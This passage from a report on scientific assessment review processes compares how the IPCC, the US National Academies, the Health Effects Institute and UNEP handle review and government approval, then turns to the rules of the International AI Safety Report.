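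Some of the inquiry's other recommendations addressed problems that arise before review. It said that authors should document that they had considered a range of scientific views, and that the IPCC should enforce its rules on sources that had not been peer reviewed. It also recommended that regional chapters use more experts from outside the region. In the fourth assessment, five of the seven regional chapters had at most one contributing author from outside the region. Kaser blamed the error on "a kind of amateurism" among the region's experts. That is harsh, but a glaciologist on the author team would probably have removed the date before any reviewer saw it.

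### Why these remedies would not make review independent

The inquiry accepted that its recommendations would strengthen the review but not make it "truly independent". It recommended more encouragement, guidance and staff, but the Working Group Co-chairs responsible for each report would still choose its Review Editors.

The inquiry suggested two ways to transfer oversight of the review from the Co-chairs. The IPCC could appoint a small group of experts to oversee the review and report to a new Executive Committee, which under the inquiry's proposals would run the IPCC's business between meetings of the Panel. Alternatively, the IPCC could ask an international scientific body to oversee the review.

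The option of an internal group has a flaw that the inquiry didn't discuss. The experts overseeing the review would report to the inquiry's proposed Executive Committee, which would include three independent members, the IPCC's chair, the senior member of the Secretariat and the Co-chairs of all three Working Groups. The Co-chairs, who are responsible for the reports, would have the largest share of the seats. This would still be better than having the Co-chairs choose the Review Editors directly, but it doesn't clearly meet the inquiry's own test for an independent arbiter.

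An international scientific body would meet the test more easily, but the inquiry admitted that it was not clear which body had the recognised legitimacy and the capacity for such a large task. Perhaps for this reason, it left both options out of its formal recommendations. Governments could therefore accept all its recommendations on review without deciding whether they wanted an independent arbiter.

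### How the IPCC's leaders and governments replied

The IPCC's chair, vice-chairs, Co-chairs and senior staff replied within a month in *Comments on the Report on Climate Change Assessments* (2010). They welcomed the inquiry and described the changes they had already made for the fifth assessment. They had chosen more senior scientists as Review Editors, appointed them at the same time as the authors and assigned three or more to many chapters. Training would make clear that Review Editors had the authority to "insist on the highest standards of quality and balance". The reply did not explain what would happen if authors refused to make a change that a Review Editor insisted on.

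The leaders were less enthusiastic about the written summary of significant issues. They pointed out that it would affect the timetable and add to the Review Editors' workload, and that a new guidance note already advised organising comments by topic and importance. Their comments on the review process did not mention an outside arbiter. They also suggested that the independent members of an Executive Committee could be non-voting advisers.

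Some of these objections were reasonable, since Review Editors are volunteers. But the Co-chairs were among the people replying, and the inquiry had questioned their role in choosing the Review Editors. In a later instalment of the IPCC's compilation of government comments (2010), Belgium and the United Kingdom asked that people without a personal interest in the outcome lead the discussion of the inquiry's report.

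Governments broadly supported a stronger role for Review Editors. The Czech Republic called this one of the key recommendations, and China liked it partly because it required no major change to how the IPCC worked. Switzerland objected that "encouragement" would need clear rules. Finland suggested adding assistant Review Editors. Japan feared that authors and editors were already overloaded and proposed starting with the summaries.

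Sweden was open to an outside arbiter. It wrote that a review process like the National Research Council's "might be an idea", and repeated both the inquiry's options. But it wanted the IPCC's Bureau to lead the work, in consultation with former Review Editors and lead authors, so the people whose powers were in question would have designed the replacement.

Governments also disagreed over letting outsiders into the management of the IPCC. The United Kingdom welcomed members from outside climate science on an Executive Committee. New Zealand doubted that three such members would add enough value to justify a larger committee, and the Czech Republic opposed any expansion of the IPCC's structure.

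Germany and New Zealand proposed a simpler reform, releasing comments and authors' replies soon after each meeting of the lead authors. Fowler would then have learned that the authors hadn't read the papers she suggested, early enough to send them copies. This would have given reviewers some of the protection of an arbiter without the need to appoint one.

### What changed afterwards

The Panel began work on the recommendations in Busan, South Korea, in October 2010 and finished in 2012. It provided for more Review Editors and new guidance on their role, and introduced a conflict-of-interest policy, which the inquiry had recommended for both authors and Review Editors.

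The Panel weakened the proposal for a summary of the main issues and replies graded by importance. Advice to sort comments by importance went into guidance, but under the standing rules authors are still expected to respond to every comment in writing, and Review Editors do not have to list the main issues after each round. One advantage of keeping the requirement to answer every comment was that authors could not avoid an awkward one by calling it editorial.

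The Panel adopted neither option for an outside arbiter. It created an Executive Committee in 2011, made up of the IPCC's own office-holders with senior staff as advisers, but left out the three independent members. It also did not adopt the German and New Zealand proposal for earlier publication.

There is little evidence on whether authors now treat review comments better, and Palutikof and colleagues left that question to others. No error in a later IPCC report has become as notorious as the glacier claim. That is mildly encouraging, although the glacier claim was in print for nearly three years before it became a scandal.

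The comments and replies for later assessments are public, so researchers could run a better test. They could compare, before and after 2011, how often authors acted on comments that pointed out a contradiction or a missing paper.

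## An arbiter outside the author team: the US National Academies and the Health Effects Institute

The IPCC declined to appoint an outside arbiter after the 2010 inquiry, but the US National Academies have used one since 1970. A committee there cannot publish its report until people outside the committee accept its responses to reviewers. The Health Effects Institute, an American body that funds research on air pollution, instead leaves scientists in control of their own text and prints an independent evaluation of their work beside it.

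The National Academies are a private institution made up of three honorary societies, for science, engineering and medicine. Congress chartered the oldest in 1863 to advise the government. The National Research Council, which runs their studies, recruits a committee for each one, usually 10 to 20 unpaid experts who write the report together. Federal agencies pay for most of the studies.

### How the Report Review Committee works

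The Academies created the Report Review Committee after their report on sonic boom damage from supersonic airliners embarrassed them. According to *Toward an Open Advisory System*, an early account of American science advice, the new procedure prevented some "obviously biased" reports from appearing.

The committee has never answered to the authors whose reports it oversees. Its members come from the three academies. In 2010 it had about 30 members, reported to the Research Council's Governing Board and took its staff from outside the units that run studies. The National Academies now list 16 members, and their description of the committee, *Report Review Committee (RRC)*, places it under the Research Council's executive office.

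A review starts once every author is satisfied with the draft. The unit that managed the study appoints the reviewers in consultation with the Report Review Committee, according to older Academies guidance that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reproduced in *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016). Appointing reviewers is probably the least independent step, because the people who ran the study help choose its reviewers.

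The reviewers read the whole draft and the statement of task, which sets out the questions the report must answer. They judge whether the evidence supports the findings and whether the report keeps to its task. The Academies tell them to set aside whether they agree with the findings. The authors receive the comments without the reviewers' names, so unlike IPCC authors, they can't discount a criticism because of who made it.

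The authors then revise the draft and answer the comments in writing. Under the older guidance, they were expected to consider every comment, a broader duty than the one the InterAcademy Council described. The Academies now tell reviewers that minor editorial comments are unnecessary because professional editors will edit the text.

A monitor appointed by the Report Review Committee checks the answers against the revised draft. The unit that managed the study can appoint a review coordinator to do the same job, and under the older guidance a report might have either or both. The monitor meets the InterAcademy Council's test for an independent arbiter. The coordinator meets it less clearly, because the unit that appoints the coordinator also has to deliver the report.

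Under the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, monitors decide whether the authors have responded adequately. They can suggest more revisions or recommend sign-off, and the Academies' Office of Peer Review makes the final decision. Previously, the Report Review Committee and the unit responsible for the study signed off the report. Every author must also approve the revised text, and the sponsor cannot suggest changes.

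After sign-off, nobody may make more than minor editorial corrections. McKitrick complained that IPCC authors had added a paragraph after outside review closed. Authors at the Academies can also add material that the reviewers never see, but the monitor should read it before publication.

### What happens when authors refuse a change

Authors at the Academies must respond to reviewers but need not agree with them. If a reviewer objected that a sentence rested on one weak study, the authors could keep the sentence and explain why they trusted the study. The monitor would then judge the explanation. A monitor who found it inadequate could ask for more work and block the report until it was done, but couldn't rewrite the sentence. The authors could also block the report by refusing to make changes.

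An author who disagrees with the rest of the committee can add a dissent of up to 5,000 words as an appendix. The chair of the Report Review Committee settles any question about whether the dissent's contents are appropriate. Reviewers have no similar right, so a reviewer whose objection is rejected can't tell readers about it.

A dispute over vitamins in 1985 ended without a report. The Research Council published the Recommended Dietary Allowances, the daily amounts of nutrients that it considered adequate for nearly all healthy people. Education Week's *Review of Diet Standards Dropped* (1985) reported that federal food programmes used them to plan menus, including for school lunches. In 1980 a committee chaired by Henry Kamin, a biochemist at Duke University, began work on a tenth edition. It proposed changing the allowances for many nutrients, especially lowering those for vitamins A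 and C.

Frank Press, the Research Council's chairman, explained the disagreement in *Postponement of the 10th edition of the RDAs* (1985). The committee thought it could change an allowance after re-examining mostly old evidence under assumptions it considered more valid. Most of the reviewers wanted compelling new evidence first. They included members of the Food and Nutrition Board, which oversaw the committee. The committee and reviewers still disagreed after months of discussion and several drafts, and that October Press announced that the Research Council would not publish the report.

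Kamin told the Los Angeles Times, in *Requirements for Vitamins A and C Disputed*, that he had repeatedly asked for scientific criticism of the figures for the two vitamins and never received any. He accused the Academies of panicking at the prospect of controversy. The Food Research and Action Center, an advocacy group, had urged the Academies not to lower the allowances, arguing that lower figures would probably reduce the food people received through school lunches and programmes for the elderly. Its director said he was happy that Press had considered its argument. Sushma Palmer, the Food and Nutrition Board's executive director, denied any political involvement and said the reason was scientific.

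Outsiders can't tell who was right, because the comments and replies are confidential. Press did give scientific reasons, but Kamin was correct that the letter never mentioned vitamins A and C. Press also conceded that competent scientists could start from "different, equally defensible assumptions" and reach different recommendations. If so, the Research Council could have published the committee's figures alongside the objections, which would have given readers more information than publishing nothing.

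The reviewers had a reasonable concern about stability. The allowance for vitamin C had been 45 milligrams in 1974 and 60 in 1980, and the committee wanted to move it back towards the earlier figure. Many people relied on these numbers for food labels and meal planning, and frequent changes without much new science could have undermined confidence in them. But the dispute was largely about how much evidence a change required, so it is hard to see how a reviewer could have judged the evidence without also deciding whether to agree with the committee.

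The Food and Nutrition Board's part in the dispute also raises doubts about whether the decision was independent. The board was outside the author team but hardly detached, since it had appointed the committee, supplied additional reviewers and then recommended against publication.

The impasse meant the loss of five years of volunteers' work and $1.5 million from the National Institutes of Health. The 1980 allowances remained in force until the Research Council published a tenth edition in 1989, which kept the standard adult allowance for vitamin C at 60 milligrams.

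### What the Academies keep confidential

When the National Academies publish a report, they name its reviewers and arbiters but never release the drafts, the comments or the authors' replies. One of these reports lists five reviewers and a coordinator and states that the reviewers had not endorsed its conclusions or seen the final draft.

Confidentiality encourages reviewers to be frank and may make it easier for authors to admit a mistake. But nobody can examine the review of an Academies report as the InterAcademy Council examined that of the glacier passage. If a monitor accepted a reply as poor as "Missed to clarify this one", the public would never know. Outsiders also cannot calculate how often authors reject comments or how often monitors send drafts back, so they have to take the quality of the process largely on trust.

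The Academies' reviews of other organisations' work can produce a more open record. In 2020 one of their committees reviewed a draft on fluoride and brain development by the National Toxicology Program, a federal body that studies chemical hazards. The programme answered the committee's criticisms point by point in a public *Response to Comments*, but the Academies publish nothing comparable for their own reports.

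In Times Higher Education's *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts*, Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist who studied three Academies reports on diet and health, compared advisory bodies to performers who control what the audience sees and hide other work backstage. The vitamin dispute is a rare case in which outsiders saw some of that work, because a draft leaked and Kamin complained to the press.

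The Academies could publish more without identifying who wrote each comment, since they already remove the reviewers' names before the authors see the comments. With only five reviewers on a report, though, an informed reader might guess who wrote which comment.

### The Health Effects Institute's two committees

The EPA and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which was founded in 1980. Both have a stake in what research shows about vehicle exhaust, and either might distrust a study that the other had paid for alone. The sponsors can comment on the institute's five-year plan, but *HEI's Research and Review Processes* bars them from selecting, overseeing or evaluating studies.

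The institute's Research Committee chooses topics, invites proposals and recommends studies for funding. It then follows their progress through reports, workshops and visits to the researchers. Its members may have supported a study for years and have good reason to want it to succeed. Their involvement therefore stops when the researchers submit the final report, and a separate Review Committee takes over. This committee had no part in choosing or guiding the study, so it doesn't have to criticise its own decisions.

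The Review Committee writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses rather than negotiating the wording until both sides agree. The institute publishes the commentary in the same volume as the researchers' report. Burbacher (1999), a study of long-term exposure to methanol vapour, is part of this series. The institute also publishes a short statement for non-scientists that includes the committee's interpretation of the results. Its policy is to publish negative findings as well as positive ones, so a result shouldn't go unpublished because a sponsor or reviewer dislikes it.

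Under these rules, the 1985 impasse would have ended with the publication of Kamin's proposed allowances together with the reviewers' reasons for doubting them. But school lunch planners would still have needed one figure for vitamin C, and a commentary that disagreed with the report would not have given them one. This approach works better for readers who can weigh two expert opinions than for those who need a ruling.

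The institute mainly commissions and reviews research and is not an international assessment body. Its Review Committee usually judges one study or a few related ones, while a chapter of an assessment may cite hundreds. The institute's Special Reports, which review existing literature, are closer to assessments. Under *HEI's Processes for Special Reports*, the institute's board appoints an expert panel to write each report, and a separate panel of outside experts reviews it before publication.

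### Reanalysing two air pollution studies

The institute's most famous review concerned two studies that outside researchers had already published in peer-reviewed journals. In 1993 Dockery, Pope and colleagues reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1995 Pope and colleagues used American Cancer Society data on more than 550,000 adults and found a death rate 17% higher in the areas with the most fine-particle pollution than in those with the least.

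The EPA drew on both studies when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry representatives and some members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard University, which ran the Six Cities study, and the American Cancer Society agreed to give the data to independent analysts chosen by the institute.

An expert panel appointed by the institute selected a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa. The team checked samples of the original questionnaires and death certificates against the data files, then repeated the published calculations. Afterwards it tried other statistical models and added factors that the original analyses had left out, such as local income, climate and other pollutants. Members of the Review Committee and outside specialists evaluated the team's work and wrote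 the commentary.

Krewski's team put the difference in death rates at 28% for the Six Cities study and 18% for the American Cancer Society study, almost exactly the original results. It found some errors in the data, but none that changed the conclusions. In further tests, the association between particles and deaths was stronger among people with less education, and it weakened when the team took sulphur dioxide into account. The original findings held up, but these tests gave readers more reason to ask how much of the effect was due to fine particles alone.

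A monitor at the Academies would not normally find errors of this kind, because a monitor reads a draft and the authors' replies rather than the raw data. Reanalysis is a much deeper check. It also lets outsiders test confidential data without making it public, which could be useful for evidence held by AI companies. But it is slow. The institute published the results in 2000, three years after the EPA set the limits.

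The reanalysis also did not end the argument over access to data. Two decades later, the American Lung Association was still citing the reanalysis in comments on an EPA proposal to restrict the use of studies whose data were not publicly available. An arbiter's report that the calculations are correct won't satisfy critics who want to do the calculations themselves.

In *HEI Oral Comments*, the institute itself said it was more important to find out whether independent studies with new data agreed than to reanalyze the original data. It pointed out that reproducing a result from the same data also reproduces the weaknesses of the original study.

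### What an outside arbiter costs

Peter Blair, a Research Council executive, told a congressional committee that an average Research Council study took 18 months (Blair 2006, *Science and Technology Advice to Congress*). His figure runs from contract to publication, so it doesn't show how much of the delay comes from review. The Research Council finished two major reports in about six months each and a widely cited one on climate science in one month. The InterAcademy Council's 2010 report also completed its monitored review within a month. An outside arbiter therefore need not add many months if the report is fairly short and people treat it as urgent.

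Some officials still wanted advice faster than the usual process allowed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Research Council assembled small groups of experts who advised government agencies orally, as individuals. Their advice did not go through peer review or carry the Research Council's endorsement. Strict review of written reports can encourage users to seek unreviewed advice instead.

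The arrangement also needs many willing experts. The Research Council was producing around 200 reports a year in 2006. A Report Review Committee of 30 would have had nearly seven reports per member to oversee, and must have relied heavily on the individual monitors. Blair thought the Research Council's main strength was perhaps its credibility, which came largely from its association with the three academies. Leading experts generally accept its invitations to work without pay. A new assessment body could copy the Academies' rules quickly, but it might need decades to build similar credibility.

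The InterAcademy Council suggested the Report Review Committee as a possible model for the IPCC, but the Council was not a disinterested judge. Four of the seven staff on its inquiry worked for the National Research Council, and one of the inquiry's two monitors was president of the US National Academy of Sciences. These ties don't make the Council's description of the committee wrong, but praise from people without them would have been more persuasive.

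A respected parent institution also has a reputation to protect. The Academies treat reports as their own products as well as the authors', and apply institutional policies during review. Legal questions and recommendations about budgets or the organisation of government agencies may need additional internal approval. Much of this is sensible caution, but authors may find it hard to tell whether an objection is about the science or about the institution's relations with the agencies that fund it. Kamin's complaint was essentially that the Academies had confused the two kinds of objection.

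An outside arbiter also does little about a badly chosen author team. CSPI, an American consumer group, criticised how the Academies selected and balanced their committees. In 2017 The Chronicle of Higher Education described complaints about two reports, on pain relief and genetically modified organisms, whose authors had ties to industry that the Academies had not made clear. Both reports presumably went through the usual review, but reviewers assess a draft's evidence and arguments and don't examine its authors' finances.

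The Academies responded by agreeing to review their conflict-of-interest policy, which they had last updated in 2003. According to *Provide Comments on a Project*, the public also has 20 days to comment on the provisional members of many committees. Outsiders can therefore object to an author long before a monitor sees the draft, but only over ties they know about.

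## Governments approve the wording: the IPCC summaries and the Global Environment Outlook

IPCC member governments commission each assessment and then negotiate every sentence of its Summary for Policymakers. This gives them far more influence than the federal agencies that pay for a National Academies report, which cannot suggest changes to it. UNEP uses a similar procedure for its Global Environment Outlook, a survey of the state of the environment that it publishes roughly every five years. In October 2025 governments could not agree on a summary of the seventh edition, and UNEP published the report without one.

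### How line-by-line approval works

After the expert and government review, governments comment in writing on a revised draft of the summary and then meet its authors for several days to approve it. The Working Group's Co-Chairs preside. Any member government can propose a change, while observer organisations can attend but have no say in the decision.

Authors explain the text, and delegates say which words they cannot accept. If a passage holds up the meeting, a smaller group of delegates and authors tries to find a compromise. The meeting moves on when nobody objects. The Panel cannot change a summary that the Working Group has approved.

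According to the InterAcademy Council, the Co-Chairs and lead authors can reject a revision to the summary that they believe contradicts the underlying report. If a delegate wanted to write that sea levels had stopped rising, the authors could point to the relevant chapter and refuse. But if the delegate wanted to delete a true sentence about sea levels, the shorter text would still be consistent with the chapter. The authors could argue that the omission made the summary misleading, but that is much harder to prove than a contradiction.

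Good preparation helps authors during approval. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the IPCC handled the carbon budget, describes the approval of Working Group I's summary in September 2013. A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that opposed the reference to cumulative emissions. Critics also complained that a figure showing a nearly straight-line relationship between carbon dioxide and temperature ignored other greenhouse gases. The chapter's authors had expected trouble, partly because of comments they received during the review, and had carefully backed up each sentence. The carbon budget stayed in the summary, though it was reportedly the last part that governments approved.

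If governments cannot reach consensus on a report, the IPCC's principles let them explain their differing views and have those views recorded on request, much like a dissent note. But deleting the disputed passage is quicker and avoids an embarrassing public disagreement.

*What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* treats the final government stage as the one exception to the IPCC's scientific independence. This slightly overstates the independence of the earlier stages, since governments take part in those too. But a government can stop a sentence from appearing only at the approval stage.

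### Long nights and large delegations

People who answered the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire raised more concerns and suggestions about line-by-line approval than about any other part of the IPCC's process. Most agreed that governments' support was important, but many worried that delegates had political motives for reinterpreting the findings.

The inquiry also reported that approval meetings commonly end with an all-night session, which can give the most influence to the people with the most endurance or the countries with the largest delegations. A large delegation can work in shifts and send someone to every small group, which a lone delegate cannot do. But the inquiry did not compare the size of delegations with the changes they won, so its evidence is only a plausible explanation and the testimony of people who knew the process.

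Governments have since acknowledged a similar problem at the UN Environment Assembly, which oversees UNEP. In December 2025 the Assembly recommended that its negotiating sessions preferably end within 13 hours of the day's first open meeting. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025), the aim was to protect delegates' health, particularly in small delegations.

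An author may sit beside their own government's delegate and have to contradict either the delegate or the chapter. The inquiry thought this would be most awkward for authors who were also government employees.

The InterAcademy Council's 2010 review of the IPCC considered requiring delegates to raise every issue before the meeting, or having them approve the summary section by section with a focus on its key messages. It formally recommended only that governments send written comments in advance. The IPCC adopted that step but kept line-by-line approval.

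### Berlin, April 2014

Governments met in Berlin from 7 to 12 April 2014 to approve the summary of Working Group III's contribution to the IPCC's fifth assessment, on how to limit climate change. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) counted more than 605 participants and representatives of 107 countries. The IPCC then had 195 member governments, so about 45% of them were absent from the meeting to approve the text on behalf of all members.

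The meeting ran late, as one would expect from the inquiry, and ended with an all-night session, according to *UN climate report balances science and politics* (Ritter, 2014). *IPCC's new mitigation report delivers stark warning for action* (Raman, 2014), published by the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that delegates made dozens of amendments to the 33-page text.

One dispute concerned how to group countries. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, compared the approved summary with a leaked draft and found that governments had deleted or changed several paragraphs and figures. The draft's sorting of countries into four income groups was one of the most conspicuous cuts.

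Grouping countries by income was sensitive because the 1992 climate treaty puts most of the obligation to cut emissions on a fixed list of developed countries. Income groups separate China and Brazil from much poorer countries and draw attention to how fast the two countries' emissions have grown. The Third Pole's *IPCC author slams report especially summary*, citing newspaper reports, said that developing countries had objected to graphs of emissions trends because they feared industrialised countries would use them to reopen the question of who should bear the burden of climate action. The graphs were cut from the summary but remained in the full report.

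Another dispute concerned international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who led the chapter on the subject, said that governments had deleted nearly 75% of the corresponding section of the summary (Clark 2014, *IPCC SPM report was greatly watered down*). In a letter to the Co-Chairs, he complained that objections from one or two countries had sometimes been enough to remove a sentence. He thought the delegates were doing their job by protecting their governments' positions, but that this gave them a conflict of interest because some of them also negotiated climate treaties.

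In the full report, the chapter on international cooperation judged that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions, had had limited effects on global emissions because some countries had not ratified it and some that ratified it had not met their commitments. The approved summary omits this judgement and mentions only that the treaty offers lessons about matters such as participation and environmental effectiveness. That statement is true, so the authors could hardly have vetoed it. Governments did have a respectable reason for caution, since the authors had rated agreement among experts on the chapter's judgement as low.

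The 75% figure is an estimate by an author of the section that lost the most text, and it covers only a small part of the summary. Counting words also gives an example the same weight as a central finding. The comparison with the leaked draft covers more of the summary but doesn't quantify the change. Together, the estimate and the comparison are good evidence that governments removed findings about themselves, but they don't show how much a typical summary loses.

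The Co-Chairs' reply to the complaint, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014), told Stavins that he had raised "relevant and important questions". In July, Co-Chair Ottmar Edenhofer and several leading authors discussed the deleted material in articles in *Science*. The Potsdam Institute's announcement of those articles, *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), acknowledged that material was cut because governments could not agree on it.

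The deleted material is still in the report's 16 chapters. This is an important protection, because governments could shorten the summary without erasing the science. But a minister who reads only the 33-page summary will miss that material, and the InterAcademy Council considered the summaries arguably the most influential part of an assessment, since policymakers are most likely to read them.

Approval can also affect the chapters. On the last day in Berlin, the Co-Chairs submitted the IPCC's *Changes to the Underlying Scientific-Technical Assessment* (2014), a list of edits to make the full report consistent with the approved summary. Many such edits are probably harmless, such as when delegates have agreed on a clearer term. But the authors' veto depends on checking the summary against the chapters, and it would be weak if they routinely changed the chapters afterwards to match the summary.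 Because the list is public, outsiders can at least check the edits.

Delegates from 107 countries went through the summary line by line and still missed some errors. The authors discovered these after the meeting, and the IPCC (2014) wrote to governments about them on 2 May. This isn't very surprising, because delegates read mainly for words that could hurt their country in a negotiation, and a wrong number may not do that.

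### Nairobi, October 2025

UNEP's procedure had worked before. IISD's *Summary Report of the Intergovernmental Meeting on the Sixth Global Environment Outlook* (2019) recorded that participants from 95 countries took four days in January 2019 to agree on the summary of the sixth edition.

The seventh edition involved 287 experts from 82 countries and more than 800 reviewers, according to UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future*. Governments reviewed drafts of the summary in writing between November 2024 and January 2025, and again between August and October 2025, before meeting in Nairobi from 27 to 31 October. Written comments in advance were the InterAcademy Council's main remedy for difficult approval meetings. In this case, they can have done little more than give the authors advance notice of objections.

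AFP's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (2025) described the dispute using minutes of the meeting. Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels. Other countries objected to language on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. The Guardian, in an article reposted by Witness Radio, also named Iran, Russia, Turkey and Argentina as objectors, and plastics and eating less meat as disputed subjects.

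Robert Watson, a British scientist who co-chaired the assessment and had previously chaired the IPCC, told BBC News in an interview carried by Kapital FM that "a small number of countries basically just hijacked the process". He said the United States had stayed away until the end, when it joined by teleconference and said it could not agree with most of the report. Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, also told AFP that the United States spoke only at the end. A government could apparently miss nearly all of the negotiation and still have a veto, although other countries' objections might have prevented agreement anyway.

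Andersen, more forgiving than Watson, called the result regrettable but defended governments' right to disagree and insisted that the report's integrity was unaffected. UN rules required governments to approve the summary by consensus. UNEP told AFP that governments had never before failed to agree on a summary for this series.

UNEP published the full report, of more than 1,200 pages, on 9 December 2025. Instead of the negotiated summary, it issued the *Executive Summary of Global Environment Outlook 7* (2025), with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' and not necessarily UNEP's. The authors could therefore keep material that governments had disputed. Their key messages include phasing out and repurposing about $1.5 trillion a year in environmentally harmful subsidies to energy, food and mining.

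The summary that governments approved in Berlin was missing important parts, while the one in Nairobi kept its findings but was not approved. At the UN Environment Assembly that December, several delegations opposed mentioning the Nairobi report in a decision because its summary had not been approved. Others wanted the reference to bring the report to policymakers' attention. Delegates eventually deleted the reference. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin is inconsistent about which decision this was, giving the one on UNEP's medium-term strategy in its overview and the one on the agenda for the next assembly in its detailed account.

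In their joint declaration, ministers welcomed the report's launch. Switzerland, speaking for 58 countries, regretted the challenges to the science during the report's preparation. Iran maintained its reservations about the report, and the United States dissociated itself from everything the assembly adopted.

### What a government's approval is worth

The best argument for line-by-line approval is that a government cannot easily disown a sentence its own delegates have accepted, which matters most when the sentence is inconvenient. Once China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil had let the carbon budget through, their negotiators could no longer dismiss it as the opinion of a few scientists. Governments can still dismiss a report that way if its authors control the wording, however good it is. Approval also gives governments a reason to read the text closely before publication, when authors can still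 clear up a misunderstanding.

The dispute at the UN Environment Assembly supports this argument, since delegations found an unapproved report easier to exclude. But the argument is somewhat circular, because if a government blocks a summary and then refuses to cite the report for lacking an approved one, approval has become valuable mainly because governments can withhold it. The Bulletin doesn't name the delegations that raised the point in December, so they may not have been the ones that blocked the summary in October.

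Approval also commits governments to less than its defenders sometimes imply, because a government can approve the summary it negotiated and still have reservations about the evidence behind it. *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman, 2014) reports that, on the day the Berlin meeting ended, twelve developing countries, including India, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, registered reservations or conditions on their acceptance of the full report and its technical summary.

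A delegate's approval also does not mean that anyone else in the country's politics has absorbed the findings. The British government takes part in approving IPCC summaries, yet *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*, as the title of one study puts it. According to the study, policymakers have criticised the reports as too complex, which is disappointing because one purpose of line-by-line approval is to produce language they can understand.

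The main argument against government approval is that states are judging findings about themselves. Recusal can't solve this, because nearly every government has a stake in a report about emissions, fossil fuels or the performance of climate treaties and would have to withdraw.

The InterAcademy Council suggested that governments' political agendas might cancel each other out. They might if governments voted, or if each exaggeration met an opposite one. Under consensus, objections are more likely to add up, since each government can remove a sentence it dislikes and nobody can force it back in. What happened in Berlin fits this pattern better than the Council's suggestion. However, governments don't always make a summary milder. They agreed to the emphasis on harm in Working Group II's 2007 summary.

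Approval therefore protects broad findings that no government can plausibly deny well, but gives much less protection to findings that single out a country, compare groups of countries or threaten a major export. It also makes the broad findings more useful in negotiations. An assessment of frontier AI would contain many findings that are harder to protect, because most of the leading developers are based in a few countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists politicisation among the main challenges for an IPCC-like commission on AI. The UN's AI panel does not need governments to approve its wording.

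## The International AI Safety Report: the Chair decides

The Chair of the International AI Safety Report, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say on its content. Governments nominate advisers to the report but, unlike IPCC member governments, don't approve its wording. Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, was commissioned by the British government after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. He has since overseen an interim report in May 2024, a full edition in January 2025, two short updates later that year and a second full edition in February 2026.

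### The 2024 rules

The procedure comes from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of principles and procedures. Paragraph 16 makes the Chair ultimately responsible for a report, and paragraph 17 gives him final authority over its scope, writers and content, including the wording of the final version. He also appoints senior advisers to support the writers. At the IPCC, governments, the Bureaux and the lead authors share these powers.

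An Expert Advisory Panel comments on drafts. Most of its members are nominees of the countries that attended the Bletchley summit, one from each. The panel should meet at least twice during the work on each report. The Chair runs these meetings, so he presides over the criticism of his own draft. The secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also helps recruit the writers and advises the Chair in all his duties.

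Under paragraphs 31 to 33, when panel members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat first try to find a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

This dissent note is better protection than the IPCC's annex on differences of opinion. But only panel members can use it, and governments nominated nearly all of them. A university researcher who finds a serious mistake has to persuade the writers or the Chair, or find a sympathetic panel member.

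When the UK government announced the rules, it described them as inspired by best practice in initiatives such as the IPCC. Like the IPCC's procedures, the rules cover objectivity and the recording of disagreement. However, they don't provide for Review Editors, a minimum review period, written replies to comments or publication of the comments, all of which the IPCC had by 2024.

Haste probably explains some of the omissions. Two eight-week review rounds, like the IPCC's, would have taken up most of the time between the publication of the rules in February 2024 and the interim report in May. But publishing the review comments after the report would not have delayed it.

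The rules also don't explain who can replace the Chair, or who decides in his place if he has a conflict of interest.

### Whether the rules still apply

The organisational rules, including the Chair's final authority and the right to a dissent note, covered only the interim report and the first full edition. Under paragraph 14, the rules were to be reviewed and updated before any further reports. In October 2025, four months before the second edition, the update log on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) web page showed that only the list of panel members had changed since the rules came out. No later version of the rules appears to be public.

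The organisers probably kept following the old rules. The same web page, which also discusses the second edition, still states that a report can note dissenting views. But a panel member who wanted a dissent note in the 2026 edition would have had to rely on a procedure that had formally expired.

The Chair probably kept his final say over the 2026 edition, although Bengio and colleagues state that its writing team "jointly had full discretion". Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim report, and his *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, both contain almost the same claim, and the 2024 rules gave the Chair final authority over both. The 2026 edition also keeps the earlier statement that he has ultimate responsibility. The claim is therefore probably about independence from outsiders, and it leaves open what happens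 when the Chair and his writers disagree.

The 2026 team also says that the writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair consider reviewers' feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate". All of them helped produce the draft. The AI report has no equivalent of the IPCC's Review Editors to check their decisions, so it is even further than the IPCC from having an independent arbiter.

### Who reviewed the 2026 edition

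The first reviewers were outside specialists who read early drafts, presumably the 71 people listed in the acknowledgements as informal reviewers. Earlier editions had thanked only a handful of individuals. Early review lets specialists correct technical mistakes while the text is still easy to change. But nothing in the team's account of the process indicates that they saw the later, consolidated draft, so a specialist who had asked for a caveat might not have known whether it was kept.

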